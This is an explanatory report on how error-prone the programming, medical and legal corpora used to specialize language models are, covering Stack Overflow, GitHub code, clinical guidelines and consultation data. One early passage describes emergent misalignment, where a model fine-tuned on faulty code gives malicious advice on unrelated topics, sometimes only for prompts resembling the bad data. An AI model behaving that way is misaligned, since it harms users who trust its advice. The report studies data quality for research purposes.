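# How error-prone are the real corpora used to specialize language models?

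## Which texts are used to specialize models, and what counts as an error in them?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large and mixed collection of writing, much of it from the web, after which it can discuss almost any subject, but with uneven competence. Many organizations then specialize such a model by training it further on a corpus, or collection of texts, from one field, such as programming, medicine or law, so that it handles the vocabulary and problems of that field better.

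People wrote most of these texts for other purposes, and some of what they wrote is wrong. For example, a programmer may post a fix that fails on newer software, or a tax guide may stay in use after the rule it explains has changed. The error rate of a corpus is the share of its units that a reviewer or a program judges wrong. A unit can be a site, a page, an answer, a code snippet or a single claim, so an error rate needs to state which one it uses. Experimenters use a related quantity, the wrong share, which is the proportion of incorrect examples they deliberately put into a training set to test the effect on the model. Comparing error rates with wrong shares is the way to assess whether ordinary corpora contain enough mistakes to damage the models trained on them.

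### Two ways to train on a field's text

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on a narrower corpus, using the same method that produced it. Developers split the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log p(actual next token | preceding text), summed over the corpus. In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, this way on 30 billion tokens of English-language legal text.

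The training loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence has the same loss as a true one if the model predicts both equally well. But the model also trains on the surrounding text. When a forum reply corrects the wrong answer above it, the model trains on both, and it can also learn that forum posts differ from statutes.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and the answer it should give. The loss usually covers only the answer: −log p(next answer token | prompt and answer so far). Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 general instructions, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. The second stage made three passes through the data and took three hours on six graphics processors. If a doctor's reply is mistaken, the model is trained to reproduce the mistake on each pass,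 and no later comment in the exchange contradicts it.

Some developers combine the methods, and many now add a step in which another model writes the training examples. SaulLM's developers used a small Mistral model to turn legal documents into conversations for its second stage. *SteuerLLM* (2026) describes a German tax-law model trained on synthetic data that its developers generated from university exam material. In the medical project *MeditronFO* (2026), 14,192 clinical guidelines yielded about 129,800 questions, and a teacher model wrote the answers. At roughly nine questions per guideline, one faulty guideline could introduce errors into several examples, and the teacher model can add others.

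Errors in the training text can make a model worse at its field. They can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. For instance, a model fine-tuned on faulty code might give malicious advice about family life. The misalignment is conditional if it appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

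### Programming: Stack Overflow and public repositories

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions. The asker can mark one reply as the accepted answer to show that it solved the problem. The site belongs to the Stack Exchange network, whose posts anyone can download in bulk. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists the posts' license as CC BY-SA, an open license that requires credit and requires adaptations to carry the same license.

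Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* how they prepared Stack Overflow text to train StarCoder2, a family of code models. They trained the models on code from the start, so this is not strictly continued pretraining, but the corpus is the kind that matters here. They started with the September 2023 Stack Overflow download and dropped questions with fewer than three answers. Format errors in the download had attached many answers to the wrong questions. To find these mismatches, the team had a Llama 2 model rate 20,000 question-answer pairs, kept the top 10,000 as good examples, and made bad examples by attaching the other 10,000 answers to random questions. They then trained a classifier on both sets and used it to filter the whole collection, which left 11.4 million questions and over 10 billion tokens.

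This filter tests whether an answer belongs to its question. An answer on the right topic with a bug in it would probably pass.

Most of the corpus is code from GitHub, the main site where programmers publish their projects. For the first version of the dataset, *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) copied 137 million repositories, or project folders. Their detector found no license in about 82% of them. They kept only files under permissive licenses, which place few limits on reuse, but later found they had misclassified some more restrictive licenses as permissive. For the second version, Lozhkov and colleagues used the archive of the non-profit Software Heritage and included unlicensed files as well. They also crawled software documentation and free textbooks.

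A license check selects code by its legal status, whether or not the code runs. The closest thing to a correctness check in StarCoder2's sources is the filter on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The team kept only those that the project's maintainers had approved or merged.

Kocetkov and colleagues also describe a clearer case of further training. The developers of CodeGen trained their model first on general text and public code, then on 217 gigabytes of permissively licensed Python files. They released the model but not the files. Outsiders cannot measure the error rate of a private corpus, so the published measurements cover public collections.

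### Health: guidelines, web pages and online consultations

Meditron-70B is a medical model that went through continued pretraining on 48.1 billion tokens. According to *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), nearly all of them came from 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers in PubMed, the index of biomedical research. The developers added 46,469 clinical practice guidelines (official recommendations for diagnosis and treatment), which supply about 107 million tokens, or 0.2% of the total.

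The guidelines were scraped, or copied automatically, from websites. According to the dataset card, EPFL LLM Team's *Clinical Guidelines* (2023), only nine of the 17 sources allow others to redistribute their text. The public version therefore holds about 37,000 documents. Yet one of the sample rows on the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, is a Cancer Care Ontario report with a notice that it "may not be reproduced without the express written permission" of its publisher.

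Several later projects draw on the same scrape, MeditronFO among them, so any errors in it can travel into more than one system.

Ordinary health pages reach medical models mostly through general web data. Medical models such as Meditron start from general models, so whatever those models learned from the web is already present when the specialized training begins. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched the general web collections behind several open models and classified the pages that supported disputed medical claims. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

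*MedDialog* (2020) presents 257,454 English doctor consultations from 2008 to 2020, crawled from the commercial advice sites iCliniq and HealthCareMagic. ChatDoctor's 100,000 exchanges also come from HealthCareMagic. Li and colleagues removed very short conversations automatically and report that they manually filtered replies containing errors. They don't say how many they removed or what standard they applied, so the cleaned dataset may still contain mistakes.

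### Law and tax: forums, court opinions and official guidance

SaulLM's developers collected about 94 billion tokens before cleaning, including 15 billion from American court opinions, 11 billion from US statutes, opinions and codes on the government's GovInfo service, and 19 million from Law Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They scraped some of this text and took some from existing datasets. The court opinions, which are in the public domain, came from *The Pile* (2021), a general training corpus whose compilers downloaded them in bulk from the Free Law Project. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection restricted to public-domain and openly licensed text, holds 6.7 million cases, over 900,000 of them scraped from 479 courts.

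The clearest example of forum advice is in *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte legal dataset that Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled and used to train a small legal model. They wanted legal questions and answers in plain English, which statutes and judgments do not offer, so they scraped two legal-advice boards on Reddit. Because they saw a risk of "encoding incorrect legal advice", they kept only posts with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes. Upvotes show what readers liked, and most readers of a legal-advice board are not lawyers, so a confident wrong answer can pass this filter.

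The same dataset includes official guidance, such as private letter rulings, in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies tax law to the facts one taxpayer submits. It also includes memos from the government's Office of Legal Counsel, and Henderson and colleagues caution against treating these as ground truth for the law.

Licensing also affects which countries the texts come from. The main free repository of British and Irish judgments forbids users from storing its pages, and Henderson and colleagues say such restrictions are why their court material is mostly American.

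The corpora above reached their developers by several routes:

| Material | Documented use | How the developers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | StarCoder2, pretraining (Lozhkov and colleagues) | Public download under an open license, CC BY-SA |
| GitHub code | StarCoder2, pretraining (Lozhkov and colleagues) | Software Heritage archive; permissive license or none |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron, continued pretraining (*MEDITRON-70B*) | Scraped; 9 of 17 sources allow redistribution |
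| Doctor consultations | ChatDoctor, supervised fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Collected from a commercial advice site |
| Legal forum posts | Small legal model, pretraining (Henderson and colleagues) | Scraped from Reddit |
| US court opinions | SaulLM, continued pretraining (Colombo and colleagues) | Bulk download; public domain |
| IRS letter rulings | Small legal model, pretraining (Henderson and colleagues) | Scraped from the IRS website |

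### Five kinds of error

Much of what developers call noise is not factual error. SaulLM's team removed stray page numbers, broken lines and duplicates. They also dropped paragraphs that looked unlike ordinary legal English, but a fluent misstatement of the law would easily pass that test. *GuideSkill* (2026) reports cutting the public Meditron guidelines from 37,970 documents to 3,938, because many were empty, too short, too long or of no practical use to a clinician. This reduction of roughly 90% is not an error rate, since a document such as a table of contents can be useless to a clinician without being false.

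The clearest errors are statements that were false when written. Jia and colleagues searched for a dozen medical examples, including the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Context matters even in these easy cases, because a page may repeat a false claim to refute it, and a keyword count would not distinguish that page from one that asserts the claim.

Other statements were once correct but are now out of date. The Ontario report mentioned above concerns scans for head and neck cancer, and its search for evidence ended in July 2011. Its advice may still hold, but readers can't tell from the text alone. Tax material goes out of date faster. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes US tax law as hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance, all regularly updated. The Common Pile's court cases span 365 years. An opinion that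 a higher court has since overruled is still an accurate record of what the judges decided, and becomes an error only when someone takes it for current law.

Code can work and still be unsafe. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting whatever the user types into a database command. It returns the right customer every time, but an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name and read or delete the whole database. Tests of whether code runs will miss such faults, so researchers often use a static analyzer, a program that looks for faults in code without running it.

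Text can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence is true. Jia and colleagues quote a medical dictionary that warns people with asthma, irregular heartbeat or high blood pressure against ginseng. A page that recommended ginseng without the warning could pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still harm a reader. The letter rulings pose a similar risk, because each conclusion depends on one taxpayer's facts and means little without them.

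Finally, a statement can be correct in one jurisdiction but not in another. Law is the obvious case, and Colombo and colleagues deliberately mixed American, European and Australian texts. Medical recommendations also vary between countries. The reference work BMJ Best Practice publishes separate US and international editions, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compares 82 such pairs to extract substantive clinical differences. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this problem and the previous one about age by keeping only the American sources in the Meditron guidelines and only the newest of any duplicate versions. After further checks for completeness, 841 documents remained.

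These kinds of error overlap, and reviewers need different knowledge to detect them. A reviewer can recognize a false claim about microchips from the sentence alone. To find outdated or foreign advice, the reviewer must also know the date and place the answer is meant for, and a study that does not specify both will undercount these errors. Obvious errors are ones a layperson would spot, while subtle errors look competent. The last four kinds are mostly subtle.

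### Why the unit matters

Suppose 2% of the claims in a health corpus are wrong, that errors fall independently of one another, and that each page holds 40 claims. The chance that a single claim is right is 0.98. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. The share of pages with at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

One researcher could correctly report that 2% of the claims in this corpus are wrong, and another that 55% of its pages contain at least one wrong claim. Page length alone can change the second figure, from 18% with 10 claims per page to 87% with 100.

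Independence is a strong assumption, and real errors probably cluster, since a careless author tends to make several. The average page in the example has 0.8 errors (40 × 0.02). The share of pages with at least one error could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if every claim on those pages is wrong, to 80%, if no page has more than one error.

The claim error rate can also be calculated from the page error rate. If P is the share of pages with an error and n is the number of claims on each page, the claim error rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), assuming errors are independent. If a study found errors on 30% of pages, the claim error rate would be 0.9% at 40 claims a page and 3.5% at 10. Converting either rate into the other therefore requires an estimate of n.

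Experiments with supervised fine-tuning usually count wrong answers, so the answer is the natural unit for comparison. But in continued pretraining, a text's weight depends on its length and how often it recurs. Law Stack Exchange made up about 0.02% of SaulLM's tokens before cleaning, so even a high error rate there would affect very little of the training data, whereas a fault in the court opinions would affect far more.

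The error count also depends on the tool used to detect errors. A detector's precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. If a static analyzer flags 200 snippets and an expert confirms 150, its precision is 75%, and the raw count overstates the confirmed faults by a third. Precision doesn't account for faults the analyzer missed, so the true total could still be higher than 200.

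## How often is programming material wrong, insecure or out of date?

Published error rates for Stack Overflow code range from about 2% of snippets to practically all of them. That range comes mostly from differences in the studies' methods, not in the code. Some researchers looked for mistakes that could crash a program, others for security holes, and others for missing semicolons, and their detectors varied widely in precision. None of them ran the answers to see whether they solved the asker's problem, so most of the figures measure how often code looks faulty to a reviewer or a detector.

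### Misuse of programming interfaces

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that let one program use another's code, for instance to open a file or query a database. Many of these commands have rules for correct use. For example, a program that opens a file should check that the file exists, handle the case where it doesn't, and close the file afterwards.

Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, looked for posts that ignore such conditions. Their tool, ExampleCheck, searched more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub for the usual pattern around each command, then compared 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with those patterns. About 31% of the posts had a potential violation that could crash a program or make it hold on to resources it no longer needs. The violations were missing control structures (such as the code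 that handles a failure), missing or wrongly ordered commands, and wrong checks before a command.

The patterns cover 100 Java methods, according to *A Chrome extension that augments Stack Overflow with API usage patterns*, which describes the team's browser add-on. The 31% is therefore a rate for posts about those methods, and it counts departures from common practice, some of which are harmless. For example, the writer of a five-line example may leave out the line that closes the file, expecting readers to add it. A model trained to reproduce the example would still learn to omit that line, so for this purpose the omission could count as an error even if it misled no human reader.

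### Insecure answers about Java security

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) checked Stack Overflow code by hand. They started with 25,855 snippets, from 23,224 answers, that appeared to use a Java security library. That was too many to read, so they ran a program that finds duplicated code and kept only snippets with a close copy elsewhere on the site. This left 8,690 snippets in 2,657 groups. Almost two thirds had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 1,429 answers, of which 644 (45%) contained at least one insecure snippet.

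The team checked each snippet against a fixed list of bad practices, such as encryption keys written into the code, keys that are too short, and methods that attackers already know how to break. A snippet counted as secure if it used a security library and matched nothing on the list, so the check would have missed other kinds of flaws.

The worst results concerned SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt internet connections and let a program verify which server it has reached. Of 505 answers on this subject, 355 (70%) were insecure. In a typical case, a programmer needs help with a program that cannot connect because it cannot verify the server's certificate, and the answer supplies code that accepts every certificate. The program then connects as the asker wanted, so the error is easy to miss, but an attacker can now impersonate the server.

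The insecure share was lower for other subjects, at 48% for random numbers, 46% for symmetric encryption (the same key encrypts and decrypts the data), 29% for hashing (which turns data into a short fingerprint), and 6% for asymmetric encryption (which uses a pair of keys).

These rates apply only to duplicated code, because the sampling left out 19,662 answers whose snippets had no close copy. Nobody knows whether those answers were better or worse. Chen and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the answers they kept had more views than the ones they dropped. Their 45% therefore fairly describes the security advice that Java programmers were most likely to see, but it is a weak basis for estimating the rate across all security answers.

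Duplication also raises the share of insecure code in the sample, because insecure snippets had more copies. The average insecure group contained 3.8 snippets, against 3.0 for a secure one. If each group counts once, 326 of the 953 security-related groups (34%) were wholly insecure and another 40 mixed secure and insecure code. If each snippet counts once, 1,319 of 3,121 (42%) were insecure. Removing duplicates before training would bring the rate closer to the lower figure, but these counts don't show whether repeated errors harm a model more than scattered ones.

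Some of the insecure answers were reasonable when people wrote them. Chen and colleagues found 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, of which six used the hash function MD5 and four used TLS 1.0. Researchers showed that these were unsafe only in 2011 and 2012. But the site's users were slow to adjust. Answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited its weakness, and at least 41% of the sampled answers were insecure in every year of the study.

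### Repeating the counts on newer data

Stack Overflow's users keep adding and editing posts, so an error rate measured at one time may not hold later. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies on newer copies of the site and got markedly different results for four of them. They conclude that researchers should treat the site's contents as a time series, but their figures suggest that changes in the tools mattered at least as much as changes in the posts.

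The clearest example is C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand and can easily leave a security hole. The original researchers ran the static analyzer Cppcheck on a December 2018 copy of the site, and it flagged 11,748 of 724,784 snippets of at least five lines (1.6%). Jallow and Bugiel ran a later version of Cppcheck on a June 2022 copy, and it flagged 30,254 of 938,643 snippets (3.2%). They write that the site now contains proportionally more vulnerable snippets.

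They also ran an old and a new version of the analyzer on both copies, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The percentages are shares of all snippets with at least five lines:

| Copy of Stack Overflow | Flagged by Cppcheck 1.86 | Flagged by Cppcheck 2.13 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 16,533 (2.3%) | 24,699 (3.4%) |
| June 2022 | 20,450 (2.2%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

With either version of the analyzer, the flagged share was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2018. Switching to the newer version raised the share by about half on the same data. The apparent doubling from 1.6% to 3.2% therefore reflects a change of method, and the code on the site got no worse by this measure. Jallow and Bugiel preferred the newer version for their main result because a team starting later would have used it. That makes sense for checking whether a published finding still holds, but not for tracking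 the quality of the corpus.

Even the old version of Cppcheck flagged far more snippets in the 2018 copy than the original researchers had reported. Those researchers had used a program called Guesslang to remove snippets in other languages, and Jallow and Bugiel could no longer obtain the same version. They also could not learn which version of Cppcheck the researchers had used, so they tried 15 and chose the one whose results came closest. It found 99.2% of the answers on the original list, plus several thousand others.

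The share of snippets flagged also depends on the denominator. Cppcheck can only assess code that it can read as valid C or C++, which in the 2022 copy was 388,749 snippets. It flagged 7.8% of those. The 3.2% figure in effect also counts as sound the other 550,000 or so snippets, which Cppcheck could not assess because they were fragments or code in other languages.

Few of the flagged snippets improved with time. In the replication, 93% had a weakness in their first version and 81% had never changed. Revisions reduced the number of weaknesses in 221 of the 5,866 snippets that users had revised, increased it in 134, and left it unchanged in the rest. Corrections sometimes take years. One snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses was still unrevised in December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of them.

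For Python, the share of questions with an insecure answer fell. The original study covered 10,861 questions that programmers cite in the code of GitHub projects, and searched the answers for the text of commands with known security problems. It found at least one insecure answer for 18.1% of the questions. In the 2022 copy, Jallow and Bugiel found at least one for 4.9% of 12,095 questions. Among accepted answers, the insecure share fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. A change of tool cannot explain these drops, because Jallow and Bugiel used the original program and reproduced the original figures on the old data.

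But whether security improved depends on the unit counted. Jallow and Bugiel count the snippets with each of four kinds of flaw. The sum of these counts rose from 3,660 to 6,506, mostly because of code injection, where an attacker can get a program to run the attacker's commands. The total number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575, so flags per snippet rose from about 0.7% to 2.7%. The share of questions with an insecure answer dropped by almost three quarters, so the flaws must have been concentrated in fewer questions. The fall in the number of snippets is odd, since the number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202, and ordinary editing is unlikely to explain it.

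#### A detector that lost its precision

The largest change concerned DICOS, a detector of insecure C, C++ and Android posts. It compares the first and latest versions of a post and flags the post as insecure if it finds at least two of three kinds of change: in security-sensitive commands, in security-related words, and in the order in which the program's steps run.

In its developers' test, DICOS flagged 12,458 (1.9%) of 668,520 posts with more than one version. The developers inspected 1,388 of the flagged posts and confirmed 1,265, a precision of 91%. When Jallow and Bugiel ran DICOS on 1,046,052 posts from the 2022 copy, it flagged 30,343 (2.9%). They inspected 1,788 of these and confirmed 194, a precision of 11%.

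The two samples differ in size because Jallow and Bugiel drew three random sets of posts at a stage where the developers had drawn one. The difference in size doesn't explain the fall in the confirmed share, which appears in every group they inspected. Among posts with all three kinds of change, for instance, the share fell from 96% to 12%. The replication paper also gives inconsistent figures for some totals, such as both 2,858,003 and 2,800,319 for the number of posts before filtering, but the discrepancies are too small to matter here.

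Differences in the program or in who checked its results may explain some or all of the loss of precision that Jallow and Bugiel attribute to changes in Stack Overflow's code. When they ran the released program on the same 2020 data that its developers had used, it flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the published number, so it may differ from the program that produced the published results. Different people also checked the results. Measuring the program's precision on the 2020 data would show how much of the loss came from changes in the posts.

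In either case, the count of 30,343 flagged posts is a poor guide to the number of insecure ones. At 11% precision, only about 3,300 of them would be insecure. But Jallow and Bugiel also inspected 600 posts that DICOS had not flagged, and judged 29 of them (about 5%) insecure. If those 600 were typical, the million or so unflagged posts would include about 50,000 insecure ones. They may not be typical, because the procedure selected top-ranked posts instead of random ones.

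#### Java encryption code

The two remaining studies dealt with encryption in Java and Android code. Jallow and Bugiel could not rebuild the original classifiers, so they tracked the snippets that the original researchers had labeled. They could trace 2,370 snippets from the older collection, of which 687 were insecure. Users fixed nine of the insecure ones between 2016 and 2023. In the newer collection of 16,343 snippets, only eight changed from insecure to secure or the reverse over five years. Jallow and Bugiel think this is probably because few users know enough about encryption to spot the problem.

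### When style counts as error

The highest published rate comes from JavaScript. Researchers ran ESLint, a static analyzer, on 336,643 snippets from accepted answers and reported that every one broke at least one rule.

Most of these violations would not affect what the program does, since 82.9% of the almost 5.6 million concerned style. Missing semicolons accounted for nearly 1.5 million, and the wrong kind of quotation mark for another 700,000. Jallow and Bugiel also found that 153,159 of the snippets (45.5%) had no rule violations. ESLint had failed to parse them as complete JavaScript, and the original researchers had counted these failures as violations. Such failures are to be expected, because code on a question-and-answer site is often a fragment meant for insertion into a larger program.

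ESLint reported 6,303 violations in its category for possible errors. Even if each one occurred in a different snippet, they would affect 1.9% of all snippets, or 3.4% of those that ESLint could parse. Other categories can also include real faults. Some of the roughly 720,000 uses of undefined variables that ESLint reported may be mistakes, but a fragment will naturally refer to variables that the asker has defined elsewhere. In the 2022 data, Jallow and Bugiel counted 8,762 possible errors among some 7.4 million violations, and found nine snippets with no violations.

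Java figures have the same problem. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (Licorish, Woodford and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found an average of 10.5 readability violations per snippet, 4.8 violations of reliability and general programming rules, and 0.5 performance violations. Readability accounts for two thirds of the total, but the categories don't separate harmless faults from harmful ones very cleanly. One of the readability violations the paper shows is an empty block where error-handling code should be. The program then ignores the error and continues, which can cause trouble later.

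The analysis covered about 152,000 Java snippets from 2014 to 2016. Longer snippets tended to have more violations, so the average number per snippet depends on how much code people post at a time.

### Out-of-date answers

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes legacy answers, which still work with older software, from invalid ones, which no longer work at all. A legacy answer in a training corpus is an error only if the model presents it as current advice.

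The team took a copy of the site published in August 2017 and selected answers with a reader's comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or any of its answers, since the thread might then be about old software. This left 52,177 answers with their comments. They checked 669 of these answers by hand and confirmed that 75% were obsolete.

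This sample can show how answers become obsolete but not how common obsolete answers are, because every answer in it had already drawn a complaint. The share confirmed as obsolete implies roughly 39,000 obsolete answers among the 23 million on the site at the time, or about 0.2%. This is a minimum, because a reader who finds that an answer no longer works may well leave without commenting.

Readers flagged 58.4% of the study's obsolete answers within 24 hours of posting, so more than half were probably out of date from the start. The share across the whole site could be lower if new answers attract more comments than old ones. Only 20.5% of the obsolete answers ever received an update. Answers about Android, Objective-C (a language for Apple devices) and the web tools Node.js and Ajax were especially likely to become obsolete.

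Edit histories cover many more answers than comments do, but they are a weak sign of error. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) examines edits to accepted Java answers as a source of improvements for other projects. *Do Stack Overflow Answer Edits Occur Beyond Java?* (2026) repeats the work for Python and JavaScript. Users had edited 41.25% of 840,132 accepted Python answers and 39.10% of 1,144,185 accepted JavaScript answers, compared with 16.11% for Java. But about two thirds of the snippets in the edited Python and JavaScript answers were identical in the first and latest versions, so many edits evidently changed only the surrounding text. Python answers may also receive more edits because more people maintain them, in which case a high edit rate would be a good sign.

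Warnings in comments often don't make it into the answer. Jallow and Bugiel used a keyword-based classifier to find comments about security, and it flagged almost 4 million on about 3.1 million posts. Only 98,139 of those posts (3%) also had an edit whose description used security-related terms. The classifier probably raises many false alarms, and editors often leave the description blank, so the true figure could be quite different. But a training set of only questions and answers would omit any valid warnings in the comments.

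### Do votes, reputation and acceptance pick out good answers?

The evidence suggests that keeping only the Stack Overflow answers that users liked would do very little to make the code in a corpus more secure.

Chen and colleagues identified 536 accepted answers in their Java sample, of which 239 (45%) were insecure, the same proportion as in the whole sample. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, 14 points against 5, but the difference between the two sets of scores was not statistically significant. A few very popular insecure answers may have pulled up the average. Their age may also have contributed, since older answers have had more time to collect votes. A minimum score would not have removed the insecure answers.

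Reputation, the points that users earn when others vote for their posts, was hardly a better sign that an answer was secure. Stack Overflow treats users with at least 20,000 points as trusted and gives them extra powers, such as editing other people's posts. In their results section, Chen and colleagues report that 71 of 208 answers by these users (34%) were insecure, while their introduction gives 26 of 72 (36%). Both figures are somewhat below the overall 45%, but still high for trusted users. Users can earn points for expertise in any subject, and someone who knows Android well may not know how to encrypt data.

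Readers' reactions are little help in spotting insecure code, as the largest group of insecure snippets in the sample shows. This group consisted of 32 answers with near-copies of code that switches off the checks on a server's identity. Askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 carried no warning.

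Studies with other detectors mostly agree. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues found that accepted and upvoted posts did not necessarily use APIs more reliably. The DICOS paper reported that 1.67% of accepted posts and 1.99% of the others were insecure. In the replication, Jallow and Bugiel report 7.72% and 6.61%, but these figures can't both be right if the overall rate was 2.9%, because the overall rate must lie between the rates for the two groups. They are best left out of the comparison. For C and C++, a user's reputation explained about 0.1% of the variation in the number of weaknesses. For Python, reputation did not differ significantly between users who posted insecure code and users who didn't.

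Acceptance may be better evidence that an answer works than that it is safe. The asker has usually had a chance to try the code and will notice if it fails, but may never notice a security hole. A direct test would run accepted and rejected answers on the asker's problem and compare the results. The nearest recent study instead asked people which answers they preferred. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, studied whether askers favor answers by men. They showed crowd workers with jobs in information technology 220 questions, each with two answers, and removed the votes and the authors' names. After they excluded unreliable workers, 184 questions remained, and the workers preferred the accepted answer in 66% of them.

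The workers preferred the answer that the asker had not accepted in 34% of cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so acceptance carries some information about quality, though it is hard to say how much. The workers often disagreed with one another, and their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In many cases both answers may have been good and the asker's choice a matter of taste. The questions were also short, and each had one answer by a man and one by a woman, which is unusual on the site. The 34% is therefore not an error rate for accepted answers.

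### Faults in repository code

Code repositories offer a way to find errors that is mostly missing from Stack Overflow. Programmers use Git, which stores every version of a file with a short message explaining each change. If a maintainer later changed a file and described the change as a bug fix, the earlier version probably had a bug.

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) applied this idea to The Stack v2, the collection of GitHub code that StarCoder2's developers used. Git calculates an identifier for each version of a file from its contents, so identical files have the same identifier in every project. The researchers looked up the identifiers of the collection's 583 million file versions in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public projects, to see whether anyone, in any project, had replaced each version with a newer one. They then searched the messages attached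 to those changes for words such as "fix", "bug", "error" and "problem".

Programmers had later changed 17.30% of the file versions, and 17.31% of the changed versions had been through a bug fix. Multiplying the two gives

0.1730 × 0.1731 ≈ 0.030,

so about 3.0% of the file versions in the collection contained a fault that someone later fixed. The two percentages come from separate samples, each covering one part in 128 of the data, and the product is approximate. For a smaller version of the collection, with near-duplicates removed and further filters applied, the corresponding figures were 10.18% and 14.36%, which gives about 1.5%. Many of the fixes had been available for years. Half of the changes dated from June 2020 or earlier, while The Stack v2 appeared in 2024.

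Several things could make the 3.0% figure too high. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the changes by hand, and three were not clearly bug fixes. If that proportion held throughout, the rate would fall to about 2.5%, although 20 cases are too few for a firm correction. A single bug fix can also change several files, including some that had nothing wrong with them, and the average fix in the sample changed about six of the collection's file versions. The rate also counts whole files, so one wrong line among several hundred makes a file count as faulty.

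Other considerations suggest that the true rate is higher. The method finds a fault only if somebody noticed it, fixed it, and used one of the expected words in the commit message. Many programmers write messages such as "update" whatever they have changed. Above all, about 58% of the file versions were first versions that had never been changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people ever used this code, since working programs are rarely right the first time, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. Version history alone cannot distinguish a student's abandoned homework from a small, correct utility.

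The same records also show known security holes. Public databases assign each reported vulnerability a number, called a CVE, and programmers often cite it when they fix the problem. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched all of the smaller collection and found 19,944 file versions that programmers later fixed in a change that cited a CVE, or about 0.02% of its 87 million file versions. The rate for Java security answers on Stack Overflow was around 2,000 times higher, but it measured something very different. Chen and colleagues looked only at duplicated code that used a security library, and checked it against a list of bad practices. A file in The Stack v2 could be about anything, and counted only if someone had reported the hole, fixed it, and cited its number.

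## How often is health material wrong?

In most studies that count errors on health websites, between a fifth and three fifths of the sites have at least one inaccurate statement. People checked these pages against medical guidelines, so the results depend on what the checkers counted as an error, rather than on the precision of a program, as many of the programming figures do. Some checkers marked only false statements, while others also marked missing advice, or treatments that guidelines don't mention. Researchers have checked much less of the text that doctors write, such as online consultations and hospital notes, although developers often train medical models on it directly.

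### How reviewers score accuracy

In a typical study, researchers enter terms that a patient might use into a search engine, take the first results, and drop duplicates, dead links and pages that require payment. They turn a medical guideline into a checklist, and two people independently mark each page against it. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of nutrition advice, most of which followed roughly these steps. The studies covered between 8 and 693 pages each, and in 18 of them the researchers used a scale they had devised themselves.

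The standard for a correct answer also varies. Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton (2023), in *Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information*, found 47 studies that had assessed accuracy on websites or social media. Researchers compared the information with guidelines from an authoritative body in 16 of these studies, with national dietary guidelines in 12, and with the research literature in 13, so the same page could pass in one study and fail in another. Denniss and colleagues also report that accuracy was poor in 48.9% of cases. The cases are studies, not websites, and accuracy counted as poor when the researchers described their findings in a cautious or unfavorable tone.

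Many studies report a quality score, which has little to do with whether the text is true. Denniss and colleagues define accuracy as factual correctness, and quality as reliability judged by signs such as references, balance and financial disclosure. One common test, the benchmarks of the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), covers authorship, sources, disclosure of interests and dates. In *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media*, none of 100 websites met all four criteria, and 94 failed the one on authorship. Another tool, DISCERN, has 16 questions about a page's reliability and its treatment information, each scored from one to five. A signed, dated page with references could do well on such tests and still recommend the wrong dose, and an accurate page could do badly because it is anonymous.

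Two studies in the same review measured both the quality and the accuracy of the same material. One found a weak correlation between the two (r = 0.25), so quality scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The other found a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In a third study, almost half of the sites rated low in quality contained accurate information.

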